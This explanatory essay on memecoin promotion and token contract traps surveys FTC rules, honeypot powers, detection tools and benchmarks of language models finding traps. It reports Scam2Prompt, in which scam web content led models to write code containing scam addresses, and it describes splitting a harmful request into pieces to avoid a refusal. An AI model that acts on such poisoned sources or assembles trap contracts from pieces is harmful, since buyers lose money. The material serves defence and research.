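Promoters could buy posts in bulk well before ChatGPT. In April 2026 the SEC sued Donald Basile and two of his companies over a token called Bitcoin Latinum, alleging that they defrauded hundreds of investors in a $16 million offering (SEC, *Donald G. Basile, GIBF GP, Inc, and Monsoon Blockchain Corporation*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Executive Misled Investors on Digital Currency, SEC Says* (2026), the alleged scheme ran from March to December 2021 and relied on false claims that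 the token was insured and backed by assets. *The One with the Crypto Paying for a Mega-Shilling Package* (Cornelius, 2026) describes a marketing package that promised 500 to 700 original posts a day on Telegram and Twitter. These are allegations, and the purchase of posts isn't the main one. But the package suggests that a language model mostly makes such posts cheaper, since a promoter with money could already get them.

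### Paid promotion when it is not a security

The joke version of OTTER falls outside section 17(b), but the FTC Act prohibits deceptive advertising in general. Failing to disclose a payment to an influencer can violate the Act. The FTC also has a rule on fake reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, and can seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly break it.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans buying or selling fake testimonials and requires certain insiders to disclose their connection to the business. The ban covers testimonials attributed to people who don't exist, including AI-written ones, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Finalizes Rule on "Fake Reviews"*. The rule also prohibits buying fake followers or views to misrepresent one's influence for commercial gain, as National Law Review's *From Gen AI to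 Gen Z (Influencers)* explains.

Guidance from FTC staff, which isn't binding, helps with several of the OTTER requests:

- A business shouldn't supply the text of a testimonial without a reasonable basis for believing that it matches the person's experience. This supports leaving blanks in the fan templates.
- A founder's relatives may post reviews if they clearly disclose the relationship.
- A marketing agency can be liable for writing fake testimonials, so the founder can't avoid the problem by hiring one.
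- Characters in an obviously fictional advertisement aren't giving testimonials. The forty otters would probably be safe.

The rule covers false claims about experience, such as a promoter writing "I bought OTTER in March and tripled my money" without having bought any. It doesn't cover insincere opinions, such as "OTTER is the best coin on Solana" from a promoter who privately thinks the coin is worthless. Memecoin promotion consists largely of opinions, so much of it falls outside the rule. Buyers also can't sue under the rule.

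The staff's examples involve ordinary businesses such as a steakhouse, so a promoter might argue that a speculative token isn't the kind of product the rule was meant for, or that his joke coin isn't a business. The FTC still uses the rule, and its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives companies five business days to describe how they will comply.

### "Everyone knows it's hype"

Promoters sometimes argue that fake enthusiasm fools no one because nobody in this market takes posts literally. This is a good defence of posts under the founder's own name, such as "OTTER to the moon". Readers don't need protecting from those, and an assistant that removed every exaggeration would be tiresome and no more honest.

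The reply works less well for invented buyers, because a reader who knows that some fans are fake still can't tell which ones. Suppose OTTER has 40 fans, all invented, and a rival coin called BADGER has 20 real ones. A sceptical buyer assumes that half of all fans are fake, so he credits OTTER with 20 and BADGER with 10. He has allowed for hype but still picks the coin with no real fans. BADGER's creator also learns that he loses buyers by being honest.

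The evidence on what traders know is mixed. The jump in traders after a flagged comment could mean that people believe the comments, or that they recognise the hype and hope to sell to someone who doesn't. In the second case, many buyers aren't deceived, but they still rely on selling to someone who is.

Ding's team also looked at whether traders learn, comparing 182 people who consistently made money on Pump.fun with 830 who consistently lost it. About 45% of the winners' coins had flagged comments, compared with 58% of the losers'. The losers' share fell as they gained experience, but it levelled off well above the winners'. The researchers conclude that losing traders don't learn enough to protect themselves. Part of the gap may exist because winners preferred smaller coins, which attract fewer comments of any kind.

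Warnings don't seem to keep everyone away either. Pump.fun marks purchases in a coin's first block as possible bot activity, yet coins with such purchases had more traders than coins without them. Some of those traders may have been new. According to Luo and colleagues, Trump's coin drew many people with little trading experience. Those people can't have known the market's conventions on their first day.

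A promoter who believes everyone already knows who runs the accounts could write "run by OTTER's founder" in all forty profiles. If he is right, the label would do him little harm, and an assistant could help him write the posts for the labeled accounts.

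## How do token contracts trap buyers, and should an assistant write the code?

A token contract can trap buyers by letting its owner block their sales or make their tokens worthless. Most of the powers that make this possible also have lawful uses, so an assistant can code them for a creator who tells buyers about them, but it should refuse to code hidden ones.

### Five powers over a holder's tokens

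A contract's owner is the address, usually the creator's, that the code allows to change its settings. An owner may have any of these powers:

| Power | What it can do to a holder | A lawful purpose | What an auditor or scanner looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sales | He can buy but not sell | Keeping trading closed until launch, or stopping it when someone finds a bug | A test sale that fails |
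| Creating more tokens | The price collapses when the owner sells the new tokens | Issuing stablecoins to customers who deposit dollars | No maximum supply in the code |
| Changing fees | The owner takes most of what he gets for his tokens | Paying for development | No upper limit on the fee, or a test sale that returns far too little |
| Blacklisting addresses | He can't move his tokens, though other people can move theirs | Freezing stolen funds | A list of blocked addresses that the owner can edit |
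| Replacing the code | Any of the above, even if the original contract was harmless | Fixing a bug | A contract that follows instructions stored elsewhere, which the owner can swap |

Stablecoins are the clearest case of lawful use of a blacklist. The issuers of the two largest, USDT and USDC, can freeze addresses, and the GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to do so when they receive a lawful order. Stablecoin holders already depend on a company to keep dollars in reserve. A memecoin has no reserve and no customers to protect in this way, so its creator has less reason to want a blacklist.

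An owner who can create unlimited tokens can do as much damage as one who withdraws the liquidity pool. In the earlier example, OTTER's pool held 400 SOL and 25 million tokens. If the owner created another billion tokens and sold them all, he would receive about 390 of the 400 SOL, even if he had locked the pool.

The power to replace a contract's code is the hardest power for a buyer to judge, because an audit covers only the code that exists at the time. A creator can make this power safer by building in a delay that gives holders, say, a week to read the new code and sell before it takes effect.

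### Tokens that nobody else can sell

Traders call a token that they can buy but not sell a honeypot. The word used to mean a contract that only looked faulty and trapped people who sent it money to exploit the supposed fault. *The Art of The Scam* (2019) identified 460 of these among 151,935 Ethereum contracts. Today's honeypots catch ordinary buyers. The best known is probably the Squid Game token, named after the television series, which cost buyers more than $3.3 million, according to *TrapHunter* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

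*Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens* covers 3,677 events in which a Telegram channel announced a token and urged its subscribers to buy at once, drive up the price and sell to outsiders. Nearly all of the tokens were on BNB Smart Chain, which runs the same kind of contracts as Ethereum. In 71.5% of the events the token was a honeypot, so the victims were the subscribers who had hoped to profit from outsiders.

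One channel announced a token called VAULT on 11 October 2022. Only the creator and four wallets he had funded could trade it normally. Another 33 addresses spent about $1,589 and received no tokens. The creator had already traded VAULT with himself to make it look sellable, and he then used his other wallets to push the price up and sell. Soon afterwards the channel posted a chart advertising a 2,000% gain, and although the price had really risen, no subscriber could have sold at the higher price.

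The 71.5% applies to channels that advertised pump-and-dumps, not to new tokens in general. It also combines two different periods, because most of the genuine pump-and-dumps took place before June 2022 and nearly all the later events were honeypots.

### Why the risk is smaller on Solana

On Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, each creator can write or copy a separate contract. Most Solana tokens run on a shared program, and the creator chooses only a few settings, such as whether to keep the power to create more tokens or freeze accounts. Pump.fun creators can't add their own trap because every coin on the site uses the same contract.

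Chen and colleagues' figures for Solana fit this difference. Only 0.6% of the tokens they labelled as rug pulls involved a frozen account. The two teams chose their tokens differently, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 71.5%, but the gap is very large. Solana buyers face more risk from hidden holdings and withdrawn pools, which a code check won't reveal. They should still check the settings, because a newer version of Solana's token program offers optional features such as transfer fees.

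### Testing a sale and reading the code

A buyer can find many honeypots by simulating a sale. The Telegram researchers built a free tool, HoneyCheck, that copies the blockchain's current state onto a local computer. Without spending real money, it buys a small amount of the token in that copy, tries to sell it, and compares the proceeds with what the pool's formula predicts.

To avoid mistaking legitimate restrictions for traps, HoneyCheck normally trades only 0.1% of the pool, because some contracts limit very large trades. It also counts a fee as a trap only if the fee exceeds 90%. The researchers chose that threshold after finding that most tokens charged either a moderate fee or one close to 100%.

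The simulated buyer couldn't complete a sale for 1,286 of the 2,121 tokens in the Telegram events. In 191 of those cases, the sale worked immediately after the purchase but not ten seconds later. Another 206 tokens took more than 90% in fees. HoneyCheck also recognised 90.2% of the honeypots in an older dataset and raised no false alarms on 967 tokens from an exchange's reviewed list. Those 967 were an easy test, though, and new memecoins with unusual but legitimate rules might set off more false alarms.

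A simulation shows only what the contract does now. If the owner can blacklist addresses but hasn't blocked anyone yet, every test sale will succeed. Someone has to read the code to find powers that the owner hasn't used.

TrapHunter combines both methods. It compares a contract with a standard one, uses a language model to judge which differences look harmful, and then tests those on a copy of the blockchain. Wu and his co-authors tested it on 269 contracts known to contain traps. Restrictions on transfers appeared in 224 of them, unlimited token creation in 111 and changeable fees in 71. With three different models, TrapHunter found an average of 85% of the traps, and 82% of its warnings were correct. Because every contract in the test contained a trap, these figures don't show how often TrapHunter would wrongly flag a contract without one.

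TrapHunter's weakest results were for detecting tampering with holders' balances, where only 28% of its warnings were correct. Some honest contracts also change balances without an ordinary transfer, for example to pay rewards. TrapHunter takes 2.5 to 15 minutes per contract, depending on the model, whereas HoneyCheck takes seconds.

### A risky power is not proof of fraud

Much of the research on "malicious" contracts classifies them by what their code allows, whether or not anyone used it to steal. *ContractLens* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labelled 21,166 of 32,141 BNB Smart Chain contracts (66%) as malicious because they contained at least one of ten functions, including fees, blacklists, limits on large trades and the power to create tokens. A stablecoin with a blacklist would count as malicious under this definition, so the 66% is not a fraud rate.

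*Detecting Malicious Intents in Smart Contracts with Pre-trained Programming Language Models* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ten categories. One of its examples of unsafe code lets the owner change the fees but keeps the total below 25%. That limit protects holders by preventing the owner from taking everything. A useful scanner should report both the power and its limit, and let the buyer decide whether the reason for the power makes sense.

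### How well language models find traps

Huang's team also asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to find the ten functions in 10,000 contracts. Miao's team did something similar with three small open-weight models. *Trace* (2025) gave a language model the narrower task of listing the sensitive functions in 91 contracts. In *The Deception Delta* (2026), Schefold gave 22 models the machine code of contracts built for the test, including some he designed to mislead them.

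| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Find ten risky functions | GPT-4.1 found 65% of them, and 49% of its warnings were correct |
| Miao and colleagues | Recognise risky contracts | Two of the three models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma, were right 51% and 46% of the time |
| *Trace* | List sensitive functions | The model found 97%, with 3 false alarms |
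| Wu and colleagues | Find traps, with help from other software | GPT-5 found 87%, and 83% of its warnings were correct |
| Schefold | Find a hidden way to take deposits | Models found 41% in plain contracts and 21% in misleading ones |

The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the models, but the help each model received seems to matter. GPT-4.1 had only a definition of each function, while a smaller program trained for the task found 95% with 91% of its warnings correct. Miao's team then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity. It was 92% accurate with Qwen2.5-Coder and 91% with CodeGemma, so their internal activity contained useful information that their answers didn't reflect.

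Schefold gave the models one attempt, no tools and no readable source code, and he doesn't claim that they would do as badly with more help. Some correctly described how the owner could take the money, but then accepted the contract's innocent explanation for it. An assistant reviewing a token should therefore tell the buyer what the owner can do, even if the project gives a good reason. It also shouldn't call a contract safe just because it found nothing wrong.

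### Whether models write malicious code on request

It is unclear how often assistants agree to write trap tokens. Researchers have tested requests for malicious code in general. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen sets of such requests, but concluded that their refusal rates can't be compared. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 requests, some contain single questions and others whole conversations, and researchers judged refusals in different ways.

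Young and Moody also report an unpublished test of their own on 13 coding models. The models almost always refused to explain harmful subjects, such as how a program records someone's typing, but refused much less often when asked to write the program itself. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If assistants treat tokens the same way, they are stricter about the wrong request, since explaining how honeypots work helps buyers avoid losing money to them.

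### Scam addresses in ordinary code

An honest creator can also be the victim. *Scam2Prompt* grew out of a case in which ChatGPT wrote a Pump.fun script that sent the user's private key to a fake trading service. Pump.fun offered no official trading service, and scammers had published instructions for the fake one on several sites that programmers trust.

The researchers tested whether this was a rare accident. They collected 28,570 working pages from lists of known scam sites, then had language models read each page and write coding requests that its content might answer. This produced more than 265,000 requests. Four models released around 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) wrote the programs, and three security services checked every web address in the code. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one service flagged as malicious.

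The researchers then selected 1,377 requests that had produced scam addresses from all four models, and gave them to seven models released in 2025:

| Model | Programs with a scam address, as a share of all requests | Requests blocked by a content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% |
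| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% |

These are stress-test results, since the researchers kept only requests that had already gone wrong four times. Even the 4.24% comes from requests based on scam pages, so it isn't the rate for everyday programming. Three-quarters of the 1,377 requests didn't include a scam site's web address, but some examples in the *Scam2Prompt* slides name the service itself. A model that tries to fulfil such a request is unlikely to point to anything safe.

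Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was low largely because it refused requests. Among completed programs, 22.3% of Gemini's and 24.7% of GPT-5's contained a scam address, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check every address only reduced its rate from 50% to 29%. The researchers recommend having separate software compare each address with lists of known scams before the user sees the code. An assistant helping to launch OTTER should also never write a script that sends the wallet's private key to an outside service, because whoever receives the key can empty the wallet.

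### Mistakes in an honest contract

A contract can trap buyers by accident. *SolBehave* (Delvecchio, Fantazzini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models by having them write parts of existing contracts. Of the functions that compiled, and so could run, only 31.4% behaved like the originals. When the researchers replayed past transactions on complete contracts, between 13% and 31% of the contracts from each of six models behaved differently from the originals, compared with less than 3% for the seventh model, Gemma-4-31B.

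*Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet, and advises against using their contracts without a rigorous security review. A creator usually can't correct a contract after launching it, so the assistant should start from a widely audited library instead of inventing its own code, and include a test in which an ordinary buyer sells the token.

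### An OTTER contract with a pause function

A workable standard is for an assistant to build owner powers that the creator will disclose, refuse to build hidden ones, and document everything the owner can do. Suppose OTTER's creator decides to launch on Ethereum and asks for a contract with a pause function so he can stop trading if someone finds a bug.

The assistant might first ask whether he needs a pause function. A simple token built from an audited library has few bugs that a pause would help with, and scanners may warn buyers about the function. If he still wants it, the assistant should settle who can pause trading, for how long, and whether the pause applies to him too. The pause should also block withdrawals from the pool, because otherwise he could stop everyone else from selling and then take the pool's money.

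The assistant could write a pause that applies to every address, ends automatically after 72 hours, and can't start again for 30 days. Without the 30-day wait, whoever controls the pause could trap buyers indefinitely by starting a new one each time the old one ended. These limits are stronger than a promise in a white paper because the contract enforces them.

The assistant should then put a notice in the code and in the draft announcement:

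> The owner can stop all OTTER transfers for up to 72 hours, once every 30 days. This also stops him from selling and from withdrawing the pool. He can't create tokens, charge fees, block individual addresses or change the code.

The assistant should write this notice from the finished contract, not from the creator's description, in case the creator has forgotten a power or the code does something he didn't ask for. The result in *Trace* suggests models are good at this, but the model there missed 10 of 335 functions, so a person should check the list.

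The creator should also publish the source code, so anyone can check that it matches the contract on the blockchain. But publishing the code doesn't by itself show that the creator is honest. The Telegram researchers found published code for 1,377 of the 2,121 tokens they studied.

Other versions of the request need different answers:

| What the creator asks for | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
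| A pause with no time limit | Recommend a limit. If he refuses, write it with a prominent warning that he can stop all sales for good |
| An exemption for his wallet while he sets up the pool | Write it so that it ends permanently when trading opens |
| An exemption for his wallet after launch | Decline |
| A pause that buyers won't notice | Decline |

The permanent exemption is a harder case for the standard because the creator might offer to disclose it. But some buyers won't read the notice, and the exemption has no obvious use except to let the creator sell while other holders can't, so an honest creator would lose very little if the assistant declined to write it.

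He can delete the notice before publishing, but an auditor can still find the pause in the code because the assistant hasn't disguised it. The time limits also remain unless he rewrites the contract.

### When someone asks for the code in pieces

A person who expects a refusal can ask for each part of a contract separately and then combine them. A function that charges a fee is ordinary, and so is one that lets an owner change a setting. Together they can trap buyers, depending on what the setting controls and whether it has a limit.

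When Wu's team removed the part of TrapHunter that links functions to one another, the share of fee traps it found with GPT-5 fell from 76% to 26%, and most of its remaining fee warnings were wrong. An assistant that sees only one function has much the same limitation.

The assistant can still make each piece of the contract safer. If someone asks for a function that changes fees, it can cap the fee at, say, 5% and add a comment explaining what the owner can do. Honest creators lose little from the cap, which dishonest ones would have to remove. The assistant can also ask to see the whole contract before helping to launch it. People often bring the assembled code back when it doesn't work, which gives the assistant a chance to notice if only one wallet can sell.

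A competent programmer can avoid all of this by removing the limits, fixing his own errors and never showing the assistant the full contract. He can also copy a trap without asking for help. But he has to put the finished contract on the blockchain before anyone can buy the token, so a buyer can run a test sale on it however the programmer got the code. If the contract gives the programmer a power he hasn't used yet, the test sale will succeed, and the buyer will be protected only if someone has read the contract.

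## If speculation is lawful, is it wrong to help with it?

Helping with an honest memecoin launch isn't wrong in itself, but it can become wrong when the sales pitch targets people who are in no state to weigh the risk. Suppose OTTER's creator announces that he has kept half of its 200 million tokens and may sell them at any time, he promises nothing, and his contract has no hidden powers. Anyone who still objects to the launch objects to speculation itself, or to making money from it.

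### What buyers can lose in an honest launch

OTTER traders as a group can't take out more money than they put in. If buyers spend 300 SOL and later all sell, Pump.fun's 1.25% fee on each trade costs them about 7.5 SOL, and they share the other 292.5, an average loss of 2.5%. Someone who buys and sells ten times with the same money loses about 22% on average.

Many gamblers accept losses of this size. Stanford IFDM's *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026) found that the bettors it studied lost 7.5 cents per dollar wagered, about what three rounds of trading in OTTER would cost.

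The creator's own tokens make the odds much worse. As in the earlier example of a hidden holding, buyers would lose 90% of their money if the creator sold all his tokens first. "We may sell at any time" is true, but a beginner won't work that out from it. An assistant could add that the other holders might get back only a tenth of what they paid if the creator sold everything.

Large holdings are common even in well-known coins. Xiang, Rish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Memecoin Fragility*, examined seven major memecoins and found that the 100 largest addresses typically held more than 70% of the supply. Some of those addresses may belong to exchanges that hold tokens for many customers, so the figure can overstate how concentrated ownership is.

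Because the total can't grow, one trader's profit must come from another's loss. That needn't be a problem if enough people buy OTTER for fun and don't mind losing, since their losses can fund the winners' profits. But if everyone buys to make money, most of them must be wrong about their chances.

### Why people buy, and what they know about the odds

Some people buy memecoins to make money, and others buy them for entertainment. In a survey of memecoin holders by Kraken, a crypto exchange that earns money when people trade, 29% were drawn by the chance of higher short-term returns, 23% wanted to diversify and 23% wanted entertainment (*Memecoin market surges*).

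Fun and the hope of profit are hard to separate. Anton, Aptyka and two co-authors surveyed 153 people with experience of crypto or shares. Those who saw more economic value in memecoins also enjoyed investing in them more, and support from other people influenced how much value they saw. Someone who joins OTTER's Telegram group for companionship may therefore come to think that the coin is a better investment than it is. In a master's thesis on three political memecoins, Baran, Kéri and Koturić (2025) also found that hype, social identity and the fear of missing out helped to keep people investing.

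Many buyers know that they are gambling. *An assessment of cryptocurrencies as a global commercial determinant of health* cites a finding that 40% of crypto users in the UK described their purchase as a gamble. But they may still not know the odds. The sports bettors in the Stanford study also knew they were gambling, and they expected to break even.

Memecoins also seem to attract people with gambling problems. In *Meme asset gambling*, Philander (2023) surveyed 643 people about assets such as Dogecoin and GameStop shares. Owners saw less risk in financial uncertainty, were more overconfident about their investing ability and had a higher risk of gambling problems. In *Investigating the Role of Regret, FOMO and Financial Literacy in Cryptocurrency Speculation*, Li, Delfabbro and King (2025) asked 403 investors to make hypothetical decisions about memecoins. Investors who had gambling problems,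 or were at risk of them, were more inclined to make risky choices. People who knew more about crypto were less likely to buy for fear of missing out.

Studies of crypto trading in general have found similar results. Meshi, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked compulsive trading to depression, anxiety and social isolation in *Problematic cryptoasset trading is associated with greater depressive symptoms*. MNAPG, a Minnesota problem gambling organisation, describes a survey of 700 crypto traders in which only a third showed no signs of a gambling problem. That share would depend heavily on how the survey recruited its traders.

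These studies can't show whether speculation causes gambling problems or attracts people who already have them. In either case, the audience for OTTER's posts probably includes more people who struggle to stop than a random crowd would.

Some buyers also borrow to buy crypto. The FCA's *Cryptoassets consumer research 2025 (Wave 6)* (2025) found that 9% of UK crypto users had paid with a credit card or other existing credit. About a third of those who used a card, or roughly 3% of all users, said it let them buy more than they otherwise could. A rule designed only for that 3% would treat the other 97% as if they too were using credit to buy more than they otherwise could.

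### Mill's gambling-house keeper

The case for helping begins with the buyers' freedom. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that when people act at their own risk, "whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do." By this reasoning, if adults may buy OTTER, its creator may tell them about it, and an assistant may help him write the description.

Mill thought the case was harder when the adviser makes money from the advice. He believed that society had to tolerate gambling, but he wasn't sure that a person should be free to keep a gambling-house. The argument for allowing it was that earning a living from an otherwise acceptable activity can't make it criminal. The argument against was that people lose nothing by deciding for themselves, without pressure from someone who profits from their choice. Mill found considerable force in the second argument, but he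 wouldn't say whether it justified punishing the keeper while the gambler went free.

OTTER's creator is much like the gambling-house keeper, since he collects a share of the trading fees and can sell his tokens to the people he attracts. The assistant's developer is closer to a printer who makes the gambling-house's posters, because it charges the same subscription whether or not anyone buys OTTER.

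The argument against the gambling-house keeper leads to a compromise in which people could gamble at home or in private clubs, but public gambling-houses would have to be hidden enough that only people looking for them would find them. Suppose OTTER's creator asks an assistant for a post for a group whose members already trade memecoins, and a campaign to bring in people from a knitting forum. On this view, the assistant should write the post and decline the campaign. If the argument for the keeper is right, it should write both, provided both were truthful.

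Mill was more definite about warnings. He thought the law could require a label on poison, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is dangerous. He also thought the law could restrict alcohol sellers because they profit from heavy drinking, though it should not ban alcohol. Both points support making OTTER's creator disclose his holding, but not refusing to help him.

Mill thought a warning was enough for an adult who wants to take a risk. He made exceptions for children and for anyone too excited or absorbed to think clearly. A person who has been trading memecoins all night and is trying to win back their rent money may be in the second group.

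Mill was discussing what society may punish or prevent. An assistant that declines to promote OTTER doesn't take away anyone's liberty, and neither does a printer who turns down a poster. So Mill's argument permits a developer to help without requiring it to.

A developer still needs a better reason than distaste to refuse. If its assistant will write an advertisement for a lottery or a pitch for penny stocks (cheap shares in very small companies), it can't consistently refuse OTTER because memecoins are silly. Customers also can't predict what else the company might refuse on those grounds. A better reason is that casinos and lotteries usually need a licence and must check their customers' ages, while a liquidity pool accepts money from any wallet.

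### Wertheimer and the buyer chasing losses

A sale can be unfair even if the buyer agrees to it. In *Exploitation*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer asks whether it is seriously wrong to exploit someone who consents to a deal and gains from it. He judges fairness roughly by the price a competitive market would produce, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's desperation or poor judgement.

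An ordinary sale of OTTER passes this test fairly easily. The pool's formula applies to everyone, and a buyer who dislikes the price can choose from thousands of other coins.

But suppose the creator asks the assistant for personal messages to 200 people who have just posted about losing money on another coin. Each message discloses the creator's holding and invites the reader to make a fresh start with OTTER tonight. Every sentence is true, but the creator picked these people because they are upset and likely to chase their losses. That takes unfair advantage of them, so the assistant should decline. In Nautilus' *How Gambling Addiction Is Changing in a Polymarket World*, a clinician describes a 19-year-old patient who had spent more than $180,000 on betting apps, crypto, memecoins and similar products. These messages could easily reach someone like him.

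The creator could answer that he had no duty to launch OTTER. If it would have been acceptable to leave these people alone, then it can't be worse to offer them a deal that they freely accept and that makes them better off. Philosophers call this the nonworseness problem, and *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* adds that there is good reason to think consent is valid in many typical cases of exploitation.

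This is a good defence of selling OTTER to someone who pays 1 SOL for an evening's amusement, because that buyer gets what he wanted. It is a much weaker defence of the 200 messages, because most people who respond will probably end up with less money and more regret than if the creator had never written to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies a deal that leaves the victim worse off as harmful exploitation, and the nonworseness argument works only when both sides benefit.

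A person can also think a deal is wrong without wanting anyone to stop it. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci 2019) defends this position for low-paid work, where an employer may be exploiting workers who would be worse off if outsiders ended the arrangement. By the same reasoning, an assistant could decline the 200 messages without calling for a ban on memecoins.

### How much blame falls on the helper?

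*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) argues that the blame for helping with a wrong depends on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how much the contribution matters, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. An AI assistant may not be something that can be blamed, so the table treats its developer as the helper.

| | Announcement that discloses the holding | Messages to 200 people who have just lost money |
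|---|---|---|
| How bad is the act? | Not wrong, if buyers are knowingly gambling | Wrong, because it takes advantage of their distress |
| How responsible is the developer? | It allows promotion of lawful gambles | More so if its rules allow messages like these, since the request states whom they target |
| How much does the help contribute? | Little, because the creator could write it in ten minutes | More, because writing 200 personal messages takes days |
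| Does the developer share the purpose? | No | No |

The developer can't excuse itself by pointing to the last row. Lepora and Goodin hold that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, even if the helper doesn't want the wrong to succeed. But complicity requires a wrong, and a plain announcement of a disclosed gamble may not involve one.

They judge a contribution partly by its "centrality", which is the share of the ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the help is essential. If there is a 95% chance that OTTER's creator would get his 200 messages written some other way, the assistant's help is essential in only 5% of cases. That figure would rise if every other assistant refused him, even though this assistant would be writing the same words.

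The fact that someone could have got the help elsewhere is therefore at best a partial excuse for providing it. Lepora and Goodin discuss the pilots in a firebombing raid, whose actions together made up the wrong. Similarly, if five companies each write the messages and each excuses itself by pointing to the other four, people still receive the messages.

Critics of speculation also worry about scale, because an assistant can help with thousands of launches a day. This worry is strongest for persuasive campaigns and fairly weak for names, logos and short announcements. People already launch thousands of tokens a day on Pump.fun with hardly any writing, and more coins don't necessarily mean more losses. If 1,000 people each spend 10 SOL a month on memecoins, they spend 10,000 SOL in total whether they can choose from 100 coins or 200. Total losses grow mainly if existing buyers spend more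 or trade more often, or if new buyers join, all of which persuasive campaigns can encourage.

### Three standing policies

An AI developer could have its assistant refuse all token promotion, help with anything lawful, or help only if the text is true and discloses what buyers need to know.

A defender of refusing every request can argue that a flat rule is the only one a liar can't get around. Buyers as a group lose money, and the creator of a coin that does nothing suffers little if he has to write his own post. The main drawback is that the rule also turns away people promoting tokens with real uses, and honest creators publish without anyone prompting them to disclose their holdings. The defender can reply that they will manage without help, but if the help matters so little, refusing it won't prevent many losses. The rule works best against large campaigns, where the writing takes a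 lot of work.

The argument for helping with anything lawful is that rules should come from legislators, who answer to voters, and courts, which explain their decisions. A company whose assistant serves millions of people can impose its taste on all of them without doing either. The main drawback is that the assistant would have to write the 200 messages wherever they are legal. Supporters would answer that a legislature can ban such messages, but that may take years, and a copywriter who turns down a job today isn't making law. The policy is also less simple than it sounds, because the same honest OTTER post can be legal in one country and illegal in another.

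Mill's argument for labelling poisons supports requiring truth and disclosure. Buyers can still gamble, creators can still launch tokens, and the assistant doesn't need to guess who is honest. But disclosure may not work very well. Belton, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptoasset Regulation and Consumer Decision-Making*, tested this for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority with 10,817 people. Each had an imaginary £1,000 to keep or divide among four investments, including Bitcoin. The researchers told one group that crypto was unregulated and three groups that it was regulated. Two of those three groups also read about which protections applied, and one of the two got further information about crypto and its risks.

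The extra information improved people's understanding, but many still believed they had protections that they lacked. Hearing only that crypto was regulated led people to put more into it. The experiment used pretend money and Bitcoin, so memecoin buyers might behave differently, but it suggests that a careful disclosure could make OTTER look more respectable than it is. The Stanford brief reports weaker results from gambling, where showing gamblers their own losses and offering voluntary betting limits were largely ineffective.

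A supporter of disclosure can reply that buyers are owed the truth whether or not it changes their minds. Someone who reads that he could lose 90% and buys anyway has made his own choice. This reply is convincing for most buyers, but not for a person who reads the warning and can't stop buying. So this policy is the most defensible of the three only if the developer also limits whom the text targets, which would rule out the 200 messages even if they disclosed every fact.

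### Who decides what counts as a scam?

Suppose OTTER's creator sells his disclosed holding on the second day and the price collapses. A buyer calls it a scam. The creator says he told everyone he might sell. American regulators class the coin as a collectible, while the British regulator says his post was an illegal promotion because no authorised firm had approved it.

A buyer's word alone isn't enough to show that a launch was a scam, because people who lose money often feel cheated even when nobody misled them. In one survey, 70% of crypto investors thought investing in memecoins was a scam, according to International Business Times' *Is Investing In Meme Coins Gambling?*. According to its headline, a majority consider it gambling, so some of them may use "scam" to mean little more than a bad bet. An assistant that adopted their standard would refuse to help with nearly every launch.

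The creator knows his own plans better than anyone, but he profits from a generous definition. The regulator is more neutral and answers to the public, but regulators often rule on something other than whether a launch was honest. A regulator can rule that OTTER isn't a security even if its launch was dishonest, and a promoter can breach British promotion rules without deceiving anyone.

Different parts of the question call for different standards. The creator must disclose what a reasonable buyer would want to know before paying. Whether his statements are true depends on the evidence, whatever he believes. Whether he may publish the post depends on the law where its readers live. An assistant can apply all three standards before the launch, using what the creator knows then, so its answer doesn't depend on whether the price later rises or falls.

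By this standard the second-day sale wasn't a scam, because the creator had disclosed his holding. The answer would be different if he had disclosed it only in the ninth post of a long thread. Few buyers would have read that far, and a creator who counts on that is hiding the holding even though he has technically disclosed it.
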